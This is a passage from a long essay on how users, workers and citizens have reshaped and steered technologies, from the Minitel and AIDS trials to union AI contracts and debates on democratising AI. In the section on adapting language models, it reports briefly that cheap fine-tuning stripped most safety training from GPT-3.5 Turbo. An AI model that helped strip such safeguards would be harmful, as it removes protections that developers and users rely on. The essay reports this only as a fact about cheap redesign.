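The idea that several designs usually work owes much to a 1984 study of the early bicycle by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. In the 1870s the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel took the rider further with each turn. Athletic young men liked the resulting high-wheeler because it was fast and rather dangerous. Women and older men mostly wanted a safe way to get around. Pinch and Bijker argued that the two groups saw different machines, a sporting challenge and an unsafe vehicle, and they called this openness to interpretation "interpretative flexibility".

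The low "safety" bicycle, which used a chain to reach the speed that earlier bicycles got from a big wheel, took about two decades to settle into its familiar form. It was helped by air-filled tyres, which their makers offered as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists laughed at the tyres until riders using them began to win races, and the tyres then solved the problem of speed for these cyclists too. Once the different groups agreed on what a bicycle was, people came to see the high-wheeler as a clumsy ancestor of the modern bicycle, although it had been a rival.

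Winner's 1993 paper against this kind of scholarship also criticised the bicycle study. He complained that Pinch and Bijker explained a design's success by tracing the groups that shaped it, and paid little attention to the people those groups had excluded or to how the design later affected anyone. A study of automated machine tools done this way could describe the Air Force, the engineers and the factory managers very well and hardly mention the machinists. Winner also objected that the method gave no grounds for preferring one outcome to another.

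The complaint is a little unfair to the bicycle study, which did count women and people who hated cyclists among the groups that mattered, but nothing in its method made the researchers look for them. Feenberg partly agrees with Winner, and says that such scholars have hesitated to take on the larger social issues. *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, a symposium paper on Feenberg's work, draws from it the questions that Winner found missing: who decided how to make a thing, for whose purposes and at whose expense. But asking them does not settle which users deserve to win, and some groups that take over a technology are no more democratic than its makers.

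### The Minitel

Feenberg's theory rests largely on two cases, and his 1995 book *Alternative Modernity* has chapters on both. One is the Minitel, a small screen and keyboard that the French state telephone administration gave its subscribers from the early 1980s. The administration wanted to bring France into the information age by letting households consult databases, beginning with an electronic telephone directory. It feared that people would reject anything that looked like office equipment, so it designed the terminal to resemble a telephone accessory.

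People took the resemblance seriously and wanted to talk. In Strasbourg, users of Gretel, a local newspaper's trial service, got into a channel intended for technical help and began sending one another messages. The operators then opened messaging to everybody, and other services copied it. Much of the traffic was flirtation and sexual talk between strangers using pseudonyms. In the summer of 1985 messaging contributed so much traffic that the national data network crashed. Students on strike in 1986 organised through a newspaper's message service. Millions of homes had terminals by the end of the decade, and the system ran until 30 June 2012.

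Minitel users had changed what a national network was for, against the plans of the engineers who built it. This was easy because the keyboard used for queries could also type messages, and the services ran on separate computers whose owners could rewrite the software. The telephone administration had no reason to stop the users. From 1984 it charged callers by the minute and passed most of the money to the service, so both earned more when people chatted than when they looked up a number. Some services paid staff to pose as women and keep men online. It is generous to call this change democratic, since users gained no say over the Minitel's prices or rules, and a commercial sex trade soon served the demand they had revealed.

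### AIDS patients and clinical trials

AIDS patients won more, and against more resistance. In the 1980s, drug trials usually compared the drug with a placebo, admitted a narrow range of patients and barred them from taking other medicines. Regulators meant these rules to protect patients and produce clear results. But for people who expected to die within a year or two, a trial was also the only treatment available.

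AIDS patients first gained leverage from inside the drug trials. During the 1986 trial of AZT, the first effective AIDS drug, some patients had their capsules analysed to find out whether they had the placebo, and some shared their pills. A trial cannot work if its subjects do this, so researchers needed the patients' consent for practical as well as ethical reasons. Patients could also organise quickly because, as Feenberg notes, many belonged to networks that had already mobilised around gay rights.

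The activist group ACT UP formed in New York in March 1987. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand protesters besieged the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines. Later that month the agency issued rules to speed up drugs for life-threatening diseases. In 1989 officials backed a "parallel track", which gave an experimental drug to patients who could not join its trial. More than 20,000 people received the drug ddI outside the trials before its approval in 1991. Activists who had taught themselves virology and statistics joined the committees that planned federal trials, and persuaded them to admit a wider range of patients and let participants take medicines against other infections. In 1992 the FDA formally allowed accelerated approval, based on early signs such as a blood count instead of proof that patients lived longer.

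These gains had drawbacks, which Feenberg's account largely leaves out. In 1993 a large European trial found that giving AZT to people without symptoms did not help them live longer, although the FDA had approved that use based on early signs. Some activists concluded that they had pushed too far, and in 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, asked the FDA to demand a much larger trial before approving a new drug, saquinavir. Other activists were furious. Drug companies have since benefited from the route to approval that patients opened. In 2021 the FDA granted Biogen accelerated approval for an Alzheimer's drug against the recommendation of its own advisers, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

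Even so, the patients gained seats on the committees, which the Minitel's users never did. The patients had less success against Burroughs Wellcome, the private company that held the patent on AZT. It cut the drug's price by a fifth in 1989 after protesters got into the New York Stock Exchange, but it kept control of the price.

### What makes a takeover possible

Both cases are successes, and a theory based only on successes can't be used to predict failure. Comparing them with the harder cases of the bridges and the harvester suggests four conditions for taking over a technology. Redesign has to be cheap, and rewriting a trial protocol costs far less than raising two hundred overpasses. Users need to be able to affect how the technology works, as patients could by withholding cooperation and drivers under a bridge cannot. Lock-in, or how hard it is to leave a system that everyone else has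 adapted to, has to be weak. And somebody must be able to overrule the owner, unless the owner profits from the change.

The conditions can also lapse, so users who redirect a technology without gaining control of it may lose it again. The early internet met most of the conditions, since anyone with modest skills could put up a page or a discussion board, but people then gathered on a few platforms that their friends were reluctant to leave. Feenberg's later *Critical Constructivism* concedes that a few large corporations now control an internet that once enhanced public debate.

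### Turning one AI model to other ends

A large language model meets the conditions well in some respects and badly in others. A tenants' federation, for example, might want an assistant that explains housing law and drafts complaints to landlords.

A tenants' federation can begin by asking a commercial chatbot. This costs almost nothing, and the chatbot's makers never had to plan for tenants, so the use is as improvised as messaging was on the Minitel. But the federation can influence the model only through what it writes to it. The company sets the hidden instructions, the price and the terms of access, and the federation cannot overrule it.

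The next step is to build a separate service around the model. The federation can write its own instructions, have software look up the relevant statutes before each answer, and replace the chat window with a form. A volunteer can now do much of this without knowing how to program, because AI models write the code. If the service runs on an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw the model and the federation can switch to a better one with modest effort, so lock-in is weakest at this step.

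Fine-tuning changes the model more deeply. The federation continues the model's training on its own examples, such as good letters its advisers have written, which changes the parameters themselves. A common method freezes the original parameters and trains only a small set of added ones, which is much cheaper. In 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples to teach a small version of Meta's Llama to follow instructions, for less than $600. Phan and colleagues needed only about a thousand prompts to make a small model far more even-handed. Because a model like this can be changed for a few hundred dollars, its design is much less rigid than a tomato harvester's.

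Cheap redesign is available to everybody, though, including people who want to remove safeguards. Other researchers found in 2023 that ten examples and less than 20 cents could strip most of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning also leaves much of the original model in place. The Stanford team had an OpenAI model write its examples, so even this independent model copied its way of responding from a market leader. Schneier and Sanders (2024) complain in *Trust Issues* that Meta keeps Llama's training data secret, so people adapting the model cannot inspect what it learned from.

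The federation could choose the data, the languages and the basic design only by training a new model, and in that case the conditions are mostly not met. The best-known attempt from outside industry is BLOOM, which Schneier and Sanders praise for its freely licensed data and code and its use of public computing. About a thousand researchers joined the project, which trained BLOOM in 2022 on a French state supercomputer, using computing time worth roughly €3 million. The model covered 46 languages, including many that companies had neglected. But later models quickly overtook it, and keeping up would have meant repeatedly paying for leading training runs, whose cost was rising fast.

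Singapore's SEA-LION, another of their examples, shows the limit of taking over a technology. Its government-backed developers trained the first versions from scratch for the languages of South-East Asia, but later versions adapt models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. The developers apparently judged that fine-tuning other companies' models would serve speakers of those languages better than controlling every stage of development, and accepted the dependence on those companies' releases that comes with open models.

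### Could AI have been built otherwise?

If outsiders can adapt AI but rarely build it, the design they inherit matters more. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov discussed that design in *The AI We Deserve*, an essay that Boston Review (2024) published with replies. He described two camps. "Realists" accept AI more or less as it is and want democratic oversight. "Refuseniks" think its Cold War origins have tainted it beyond repair, a view close to Dan McQuillan's claim that nobody can reform AI. Morozov thought both camps wrongly treated existing AI as the only kind possible.

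Morozov's own history begins in the 1950s, when military and corporate money paid for programs that pursued fixed goals, such as the General Problem Solver of 1957. He called the institutions that wanted such programs the Efficiency Lobby. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later acknowledged that the field would have grown much more slowly if it had needed to win over physicists and biologists on advisory committees. Morozov contrasted this fixed-goal approach with an idea from the engineer Hans Otto Storm, who imagined a Stone Age stroller picking up a stone because its shape suggests a spearhead, and so finding the purpose in the material. Morozov wanted computing that would help people discover purposes in this way, an ability he called ecological reason.

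He admits that generative AI already allows some of this. In an afternoon, with ChatGPT writing the code, he combined three AI services into an app that produces stories around the German words he keeps forgetting. But one of the services cost $99 a month, and none of the providers had a reason to let learners reuse one another's stories, since each new request earned them money. His complaint is about ownership and pricing, and would apply to a model of any design.

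The historical argument is weaker, because nobody can rerun the Cold War to test it and the same military money produced very different technologies. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, replied that defence funding under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had supported early personal computing and the network that became the internet. Tang thought the trouble started when Congress stopped the military from paying for basic research, which left networking to corporate monopolies. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist whose work Morozov discusses, answered that the useful question is how things might be different in future. He doubted that government control would be an improvement, given existing governments.

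The replies disagree most sharply about what the companies did to AI. Schneier and Sanders think they captured a field that many people had created, as they captured the internet, so a public owner could take it back. The musician Brian Eno, in *AI's Walking Dog*, likewise worries less about the technology than about who owns it. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue in the same forum that a few firms did more than capture the field. They say the belief that a bigger model is a better one benefits the companies that own the computers and has shaped what everyone counts as progress. In Boston Review, the writer Wendy Liu made the related point about values that a sales bot pushes customers to spend more because a company wants the money, not because doing so is intelligent.

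BLOOM's makers had public money and no shareholders, yet they built a model of 176 billion parameters, one billion more than OpenAI's GPT-3. This fits the view that industry sets the standard for everyone, but the pursuit of scale probably reflects the technique as well as corporate preference, because Chinese laboratories, public projects and American companies have all found that larger models can do more. It is much easier to change what a model is for, what it costs and whom it serves than how much computing power it needs.

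Morozov later applied his argument to the left in *Socialism After AI*, an essay in The Ideas Letter. He complains that socialists treat technology as neutral equipment that they can redirect once they hold power. The left accelerationists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams express a subtler version of this view. He thinks that people form their values partly by using a technology, so no assembly can settle in advance what AI should do. He wants cities, cooperatives and social movements to run many AI projects of their own, with real resources, and to drop those that fail.

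His main target was the historian Aaron Benanav, who has designed an economy in which elected investment boards, not profit-seeking investors, decide which large projects to fund. Benanav answered in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that a society can't fund everything. In his example, a school may freely try existing AI tools, but a new system for a whole district might take 20 to 30 million of the 100 million points (his economy's investment money) that the education sector can spend in a year. Somebody has to weigh it against other needs, above all the switch to clean energy. His point about scarcity doesn't depend on his claim that AI agents "remain undelivered", which is out of date, since agents now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day.

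In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov rejected the terms of the question, arguing that efficiency is itself a product of capitalism and that even good values feel alien when they arrive ready-made from a distant committee. He also denied opposing collective control, pointing out that he had asked for large-scale institutions and resources. But that request makes Benanav's question harder to avoid.

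The costs of adapting and training AI suggest that Morozov and Benanav are each partly right. A school or a tenants' federation can instruct or fine-tune an open model for little money and without anyone's permission, so Morozov's experiments can begin under present ownership. Training a large model uses money and electricity that could have gone elsewhere, so a body like Benanav's boards has to choose between these uses. Morozov's warning matters most at that stage, because teachers who had no part in the choice may see the public model much as they would one from Google.

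## What happened when workers and citizens tried to steer technology?

Benanav's elected investment boards are only a proposal, but workers and citizens have tried several times to steer technology. Most of these attempts began in the 1970s and 1980s, when unions were strong and computers were new to most workplaces.

### The Lucas plan

Lucas Aerospace was Europe's largest maker of aircraft systems and equipment, and about half of its output was military. Between 1970 and 1975 it laid off some 5,000 workers. Shop stewards, the workplace representatives elected by union members, had meanwhile formed a "combine", a joint committee covering all thirteen British sites and both manual and office staff. In November 1974 its members asked Tony Benn, Labour's industry secretary, to nationalise the company. Benn had no power to do so, but suggested that they work out what else they could make with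 their skills and machines.

Thorne's *Shaping digital futures in work and society* uses archives and interviews to reconstruct what the Lucas Aerospace shop stewards did next. They wrote to 180 academics for ideas and got three replies, so they sent a questionnaire to their own colleagues, asking what each plant could do and what it might make instead. The answers led to 150 product ideas, including a heat pump, a bus that could also run on rails, and a vehicle for children with spina bifida. The stewards wanted products that met a need, saved energy and provided plenty of skilled work, and they also wanted to change how people worked. One later proposal was a computerised lathe that its operator could program, which would have kept knowledge on the shop floor much as record-playback did. The Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Steward Committee (1976) subtitled its plan "a contingency strategy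 as a positive alternative to recession and redundancies".

Lucas rejected the plan within months, arguing that aircraft were already socially useful. It backed only the heat pump, and the Department of Energy paid half the cost of the trial. Local managers had at first called the heat pump unviable, although they had signed for a document forecasting a European market of nearly £1 billion by 1985.

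McLoughlin (2017), in *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry*, used government files to explain why nobody overruled the managers. After Benn moved to another department in 1975, the remaining industry ministers told the stewards to go through the recognised unions. The Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, which insisted on handling all contact with ministers, replied that its constitution did not provide for recognising combines. It then held its own talks with Lucas about jobs. The stewards had no standing with the company, the government or the official union leadership.

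The stewards were partly responsible for this. Phil Asquith, one of them, told Thorne that Benn had offered to arrange talks between the government, the company and the combine. The stewards refused because they did not want to share responsibility for a plan based on profit. By 1976 they were asking for such a meeting, but the ministers who could have arranged it were no longer sympathetic.

The plan also had economic weaknesses. Les Huckfield, one of the ministers, thought changing over from military work would take about five years, and warned that new products might take jobs from workers who already made similar things. Grahame Thompson, reviewing a book about the plan in Marxism Today in 1982, thought the stewards should have concentrated on a few products that would sell, and noted that they had not shown that the range was financially viable. Thorne points out that a French railway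 company was testing a road-rail vehicle in 2022, but this does not show that Lucas could have sold one in 1976.

Thorne counts the plan as a partial success because management threatened 2,000 redundancies in 1977 but only 100 people lost their jobs. The threat of bad publicity may well have helped. But the Confederation also claimed credit for saving jobs, through a new factory near Liverpool, and there is no comparable company without a plan against which to check these claims.

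### Unions and computers in Scandinavia

Norwegian metalworkers had better support. From 1971 their union worked with Kristen Nygaard, a mathematician and computer scientist, to study planning and data processing from the employees' point of view. In 1975 Norwegian unions won an agreement that let them appoint "data shop stewards" to deal with new computer systems. Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark.

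From 1977, Swedish law also required employers to negotiate with the local union before making a major change in production. Prime Minister Olof Palme called this the country's greatest reform since universal suffrage. However, Ehn explains in *Scandinavian Design* that if the two sides could not agree, the employer kept the exclusive right to decide. Researchers who advised unions also found that the systems on sale left little to negotiate about, because suppliers had designed them for management. They concluded that unions would have to help design the technology.

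UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to about 1985, was the most ambitious attempt. The Nordic printing unions started it because computers were replacing the skilled workers who laid out newspaper pages. Lundin (2011), in *Designing Democracy*, describes a team of about fifteen people, funded mostly by Swedish public bodies. Five came from the printing unions, and the rest were researchers, whom Lundin describes as politically radical. A tax on employers' wage bills funded the research institute that housed much of the work.

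Printers could not easily say what they wanted from a machine they had never used, so the researchers built imitations. They carved computer mice out of wood, made a laser printer out of cardboard and pinned pictures of screens to the wall. Printers then laid out a page with these props and found out what they needed by doing the work. In 1983 the team turned the results into a list of requirements, which unions used in bargaining. Meanwhile, a state-owned supplier was developing a real system, and the newspaper Aftonbladet tried out the system's image-processing part.

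The pilot did not become the model the team had hoped for. Lundin reports that its researchers blamed a lack of cooperation between unions. Four of them, including Bødker and Ehn, gave a fuller explanation in *Co-operative Design*, a conference talk from 2000. They said that managers opposed the unions' proposed changes to work, while the unions opposed the managers' proposed technology. By the researchers' own account, work did not become much more rewarding at the time. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish printers had kept their occupation to a much greater extent than printers in Britain and the United States, but Swedish unions were stronger in every respect, so UTOPIA may have had little to do with it.

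The project's methods outlived it, and designers now commonly test cardboard or paper versions of a product with its future users, a practice known as participatory or cooperative design. Bødker and colleagues observed with some irony that by the 1990s big companies were adopting much of what the unions had demanded, because managers had discovered that it raised productivity. The STEPS Centre, a British research institute, notes that ideas from the Lucas plan also influenced participatory design, but "in forms appropriated to the needs of capital". Designers kept the methods that improved products but mostly dropped those that gave unions more power.

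A Swedish white-collar union had more practical success with a much simpler method, certifying computer screens that met its health and environmental standards. Manufacturers sought the label because buyers wanted it. By 2000 more than 100 million people were using certified equipment, most of them unaware that a union had set the standard.

### Chile's Cybersyn

In Chile, the government wanted to build a socialist technology. Salvador Allende became president in November 1970 and put dozens of large companies under state control in his first year. The government had nobody to coordinate these companies, and its statistics were six months old. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves through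 feedback. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) tells the story of Cybersyn, the system Flores and Beer designed.

Cybersyn had four parts. A network of telex machines, which sent typed messages over telephone lines, would carry figures from each factory to Santiago every day. Software on a single mainframe computer would look for unusual changes and warn the factory's manager, who would have a fixed time to solve the problem before the software alerted the next level up. A simulator would let officials try out economic policies. Finally, officials would meet in an operations room with seven chairs and large buttons in place of keyboards. Beer said the buttons would also suit workers' committees, but they were also meant to replace female typists, whom the designers evidently did not count as workers.

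The telex network was the only part of Cybersyn that the government used regularly. Artists drew the operations room's charts by hand, and the simulator never got beyond experiments. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972 to paralyse the country, officials exchanged some 2,000 telex messages a day to find fuel, open roads and direct about 200 loyal trucks. But *Project Cybersyn* (2022), critical notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, points out that these officials used neither the software nor any cybernetic theory, and that telegrams would have served as well. The strike ended when Allende brought generals into his cabinet. By May 1973 the system covered, to some degree, 26.7% of nationalised firms, which earned half the sector's revenue.

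Cybersyn also failed to give workers a say. Beer wanted them to model their own factories, but according to Medina, engineers often condescended to workers or dealt only with managers, and most workers never knew the system existed. Staff sent warnings to the factory and to headquarters at the same time, so managers lost their chance to solve problems themselves first. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa asked Beer for similar systems, which suggests that the design was less socialist than its makers believed.

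The army overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973 and dismantled the operations room, so nobody knows whether Cybersyn would have become more democratic. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) dismisses it as a masterful branding effort by a small faction. That seems harsh, since the telex network gave the government usable figures within days, but it is plausible that a small faction drove the project. Chilean workers had far more influence when they occupied their factories. Fewer than a quarter of the firms that the government took over in the first year were on its own list of targets, and workers' strikes and occupations led to many of the other takeovers.

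### Citizens' panels in Denmark and Taiwan

Denmark tried to involve people who had no stake in a technology as workers or owners. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up in the mid-1980s, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on genetic engineering in industry and farming. The organisers picked about fourteen lay people of different ages, occupations and backgrounds. The panel studied the subject over two weekends, then chose its own questions and experts. It questioned the experts in public for several days, wrote a report its members could agree on, and presented it to politicians and the press.

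Parliament did not have to act on the report, but after the 1987 conference it left the genetic engineering of animals out of a national research programme, as the panel had recommended. Other countries copied the method, usually with less effect, because few of their parliaments had asked for the advice. Danish politicians had found the conferences useful for 25 years, but nobody had a right to them, and in 2011 and 2012 the state withdrew the Board's funding and legal status. The Board continued as a private foundation.

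Taiwan's vTaiwan process began after students occupied the parliament in 2014 to protest against a trade deal with China. A government minister asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, for a better way to consult the public on new laws, and Audrey Tang helped build it. Its best-known case concerned Uber, whose drivers carried passengers without taxi licences.

In 2015 vTaiwan asked the public about Uber through Polis, an online tool. Participants write short statements, and others agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, which removes the main opportunity for abuse. The software then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements win support in every group. Participants first split into supporters and opponents of Uber. As people wrote new statements to attract votes from the other side, they found that most wanted drivers to be insured and registered, and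 ordinary taxis to become as good as Uber. Officials then put these points to Uber and the taxi trade at a meeting that anyone could watch online.

The government's new rules of 2016 followed much of this and allowed licensed taxis to work through apps. Uber did not immediately comply, and it took fines to make a foreign company follow rules that public discussion had settled. Uber suspended its service for two months in 2017 after the government raised the fines, then came back using drivers and cars from rental firms. In 2019 the government closed that route as well, and Uber moved to licensed taxis.

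By 2018 vTaiwan had discussed 26 issues, and its organisers said the government had taken some action on about 80% of them. "Some action" is a loose measure, and officials had chosen most of the issues. Because the government had no duty to respond, the volunteers who ran vTaiwan had less reason to continue, and the process handled fewer issues in later years.

### The measured evidence

These cases are a very selective sample. Historians study them because they were dramatic and left good records, often written by participants who wanted others to try again. Attempts that failed at the first meeting left no archive, and neither did thousands of successful but routine agreements about new machines. All but the Taiwanese case also began when unions and the left were unusually confident. The sample can show what may go wrong, but not how often participation works.

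German company law allows a better test. Codetermination gives German employees seats on the supervisory board, which appoints a company's managers and approves its major decisions. Until 1994 every stock corporation except small family firms had to give employees a third of the seats. A reform then exempted corporations with fewer than 500 employees if they were founded after 10 August 1994, but older corporations had to keep the arrangement. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) compared firms founded shortly before the reform with firms founded shortly after. The earlier founders could not have planned around a law that did not yet exist, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The economists also checked that firms of a type the law did not affect showed no similar difference between those founded before and after the reform.

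Opponents of codetermination had long predicted that owners would invest less if workers could claim a share of the returns. Jäger and colleagues found no sign of this, and if anything firms with worker directors invested more. But worker directors did not raise wages or the share of income that went to workers. Finland gave workers at larger firms a right to representation in 1991, and research there found that this raised productivity slightly and improved job quality slightly at most.

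The result suggests that worker directors don't drive away capital, but also that board seats alone won't give workers a share of the gains from new machines. Workers hold only a third of the seats, so shareholders can still win every vote. The German study did not cover the coal and steel companies where workers have half the seats, and it did not measure which technologies the firms chose.

Works councils have a more direct say in the choice of technology. German employees can elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. A council cannot strike, but the employer needs its consent to introduce technical equipment that can monitor employees, which includes much modern software. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation board makes a binding decision. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense.

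Sebastian Findeisen, Wolfgang Dauth and Oliver Schlenker (2024) followed German factories before and after they bought industrial robots. Workers in factories with a works council were less likely to lose or leave their jobs when the robots arrived, and older workers benefited most. The councils did not reduce the number of robots, but they seem to have persuaded employers to buy better ones and provide more training. Productivity in these factories also grew faster afterwards.

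This is the most encouraging result for technoprogressives in the literature, because the firms kept the machine, the workers kept their jobs and output rose. However, employees decide whether to form a council, so factories with councils may be better managed or have more loyal workers to begin with. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) found that German workplaces with councils had less digital technology on average, except where many jobs were physically demanding. But in a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, employee representation was associated with more use of robots. Councils probably support machines that relieve heavy work more readily than machines that watch people or replace them.

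### Bargaining over automation and AI

American workers have few works councils and seldom sit on company boards, so they have to negotiate about technology through union contracts. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the agreement that followed, studios could not treat text from an AI model as a writer's work, so they could not use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios also had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. They could not require writers to use AI, but a writer could choose to use it if the studio agreed.

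The writers allowed the technology but made sure that a studio could not save money by having a model write a poor first draft and paying a person less to fix it. The agreement did not settle whether studios could train models on writers' scripts, though the guild reserved the right to object. It expired on 1 May 2026. Three years is a normal term for a union contract, but in that time AI models went from writing passable paragraphs to completing whole projects.

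Video game actors struck for nearly a year and approved a contract in July 2025. The contract requires companies to get an actor's consent before making a digital copy of the actor's voice or body, and to say what they will use it for. Actors can also withdraw permission to generate new material during a strike, so companies cannot replace strikers with their digital copies. In 2023, Las Vegas hotel workers negotiated severance pay of $2,000 per year of service for anyone who loses a job to technology.

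Unions that win contract terms on AI still have to enforce them. Journalists at the news site Politico had a contract requiring 60 days' notice and human oversight for AI that affected their work. The company nevertheless published AI-written summaries of live political events and launched an AI tool for subscribers. In late 2025, more than a year after the first summaries appeared, an arbitrator ruled that it had broken the agreement.

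Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have gone furthest in limiting automation. They struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. The contract raises wages by 62% and keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without human involvement. Employers may bring in partly automated cranes, but must add union jobs alongside them.

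The case for the ban on port automation is stronger than economists usually acknowledge. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. If so, the gains from automation come largely from lower wage bills, and the public loses little by doing without it. But this evidence is about past automation, and a ban until 2030 also blocks any better machines that firms develop before then. The ban protects about 25,000 people who can stop imports by striking, a power most workers lack.

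West Coast dockworkers had made a more technoprogressive bargain in 1960. They let employers mechanise freely in return for about $29 million over five and a half years to guarantee earnings and fund early retirement. Employers also agreed not to lay off anyone in the main workforce. Shipping containers then eliminated most of the old work. Existing union members shared the gains, but younger people who might have had those jobs got nothing because nobody bargained for them.

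### What gave participants influence

The cases differ less in the quality of the participants' ideas than in what happened when an owner or a government said no.

| Case | Power when the other side refused | Money | Technical help | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas plan | None beyond publicity and local strikes | One half-funded trial, and a charity's grant for research | The workers' own engineers | Just over a year to draft, then about three years of refusals |
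| UTOPIA | A right to negotiate, but the employer decided | Public research funds | Computer scientists, full time | About five years |
| Cybersyn | The state owned the firms, but workers had no formal control of the system | State | Chilean engineers and British consultants | 22 months, until the coup |
| Danish conferences | None, though parliament was listening | State, until 2012 | Experts whom the panel chose | Months for each subject |
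| vTaiwan | None, though ministers had promised to respond | Volunteers and officials | Volunteer programmers | Weeks online, then a year or more to make rules |
| German works councils | Consent needed for monitoring technology, with binding conciliation | Employer | An expert at the employer's cost | Permanent |
| Writers' agreement | A strike | Members' lost pay | Members' knowledge of the work | Three-year contract |

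Legal power matters most, but it is not enough on its own. Swedish unions could make employers negotiate, but found that this achieved little when every system on the market had the same design. The UTOPIA project had the technical help to design an alternative, but no power to make a newspaper buy it. Works councils have both a right to refuse and paid advice, which is probably why they have the best measured results.

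Strikes can substitute for legal rights, but only for workers whom employers cannot quickly replace. This is a serious weakness when workers use strikes to steer AI, because the better a model does someone's job, the less a strike costs the employer. The studios still needed writers in 2023, but a call centre union may find that its strike threat no longer works by the time its contract comes up for renewal. It therefore makes sense to secure legal rights while strikes still work.

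### Slow, captured or decorative?

Participation is sometimes too slow for a fast-moving technology, as critics say. UTOPIA took five years, which would be far too slow for a language model that its maker replaces within months. But participants can be faster than officials. The Department of Energy took eighteen months to turn down the Lucas stewards' request for money, longer than the stewards had taken to write their plan. Polis collected opinions on Uber within weeks. Permanent bodies such as works councils are also faster than one-off exercises, because nobody has to recruit and train a new group for every decision.

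The charge that articulate people take over is better supported. Senior skilled men led the Lucas combine. Women, most of whom worked in the offices, very rarely came to its meetings, and a personnel officer told Thorne that the plan "passed over the heads of most people". At one site, workers winding tiny electric motors did not know the parts went into cruise missiles. Lundin thinks UTOPIA owed its results partly to printing unions that were unusually intellectual and technically minded. The Taiwanese participants were people with an internet connection and an interest in regulation. Denmark's method of selecting an ordinary, varied panel avoids much of this, although the organisers still choose the subject and who may take part. Managers and ministers are also few, articulate and mostly unrepresentative, so it is fairer to compare the participants with them than with a perfect assembly.

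The hardest problem to solve is participation without influence, which can happen even when a company consults people sincerely. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (Gautam, 2024) cites a review of 80 AI projects that described themselves as participatory. Only three involved the people concerned throughout, and only ten let them help decide what the AI was for. In the other 70, somebody had already decided to build the system, and participants could at most improve it. Similarly, if Beer's engineers in Chile asked for workers' help at all, it was with models of factories in a system that others had designed.

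Participants can check whether they have real influence by asking what would happen if the answer were no. German employers must negotiate or go to conciliation before installing monitoring software, and a Hollywood studio that made its writers use AI would have broken a contract. Lucas's managers, by contrast, were free to decline their workers' proposals.

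## What would it mean to democratise AI?

AI companies often promise to "democratise" AI, by which they usually mean letting more people use their products. Microsoft announced in 2016 that it would take AI out of the ivory tower and build it into every application on every device. This would give customers wider access to AI, but no say in what the company built next.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the term. Democratising the use of AI means making it cheap and easy enough for most people to use. Democratising its development means helping more people build and adapt models, as a thousand volunteers did with the language model BLOOM. Democratising profits means sharing the money from AI beyond the companies that own it. Democratising governance means giving people affected by AI some influence over who may build, release and use it.

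Companies find it easy to promise a share of their profits. Seger and colleagues describe a "Windfall Clause", under which a company would commit to giving away part of its profits in any year when those profits exceeded, for instance, 1% of the world's economic output. That output is well over $100 trillion, so the company would owe nothing until it made more than $1 trillion in a year, several times the largest annual profit any company has made.

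### How the four meanings conflict

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers, case by case, to prevent misuse. Someone leaked the weights about a week later, and anyone could then download and alter the model. The leak democratised use and development far more than Meta had planned. It also made that model impossible to govern, because neither Meta nor a parliament could recall the copies.

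Some companies release weights deliberately, as Stability AI did in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, defended openness by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the most powerful technology in the world. But Stability AI was also unelected, and by releasing the model it decided for everyone that people should be free to make fake pictures of one another.

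People can benefit from an AI tool without having access to it. A tool that searches for new medicines can also search for poisons, and few people outside pharmaceutical research have any use for it. Seger and colleagues suggest that a few approved users could run such a tool while everyone gets the medicines. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) extends this idea to AI as a whole, suggesting that an egalitarian might leave control with trusted parties and share the gains through taxes and a basic income. This arrangement resembles Mumford's "magnificent bribe", and it gives the public little protection if the trusted parties later decide to share less.

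Seger and colleagues conclude that democratising governance takes priority over the other three kinds of democratisation. Wider use, wider development and even shared profits can do harm, so they are good only if the people affected would choose them. A speaker in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Building the Field of Democratic AI* argued similarly that the other gains are not "really that sticky" without strong governance. That is true of cheap access, which a company can withdraw, as OpenAI did in mainland China, but not of open weights.

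Putting governance first also assumes that the public has a fair way to decide and the power to enforce its decision. A dissident in Tehran has no such vote, but may be able to run an open model today. American voters could restrict American open models, but the strongest open models are Chinese, and American law does not bind developers like Moonshot. Seger and colleagues are more persuasive when they suggest that people who only mean wider access should say "broad accessibility" instead of "democratisation".

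### The case against involving the public

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks the public is already involved enough in decisions about AI. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he made five objections to involving more people in more of these decisions.

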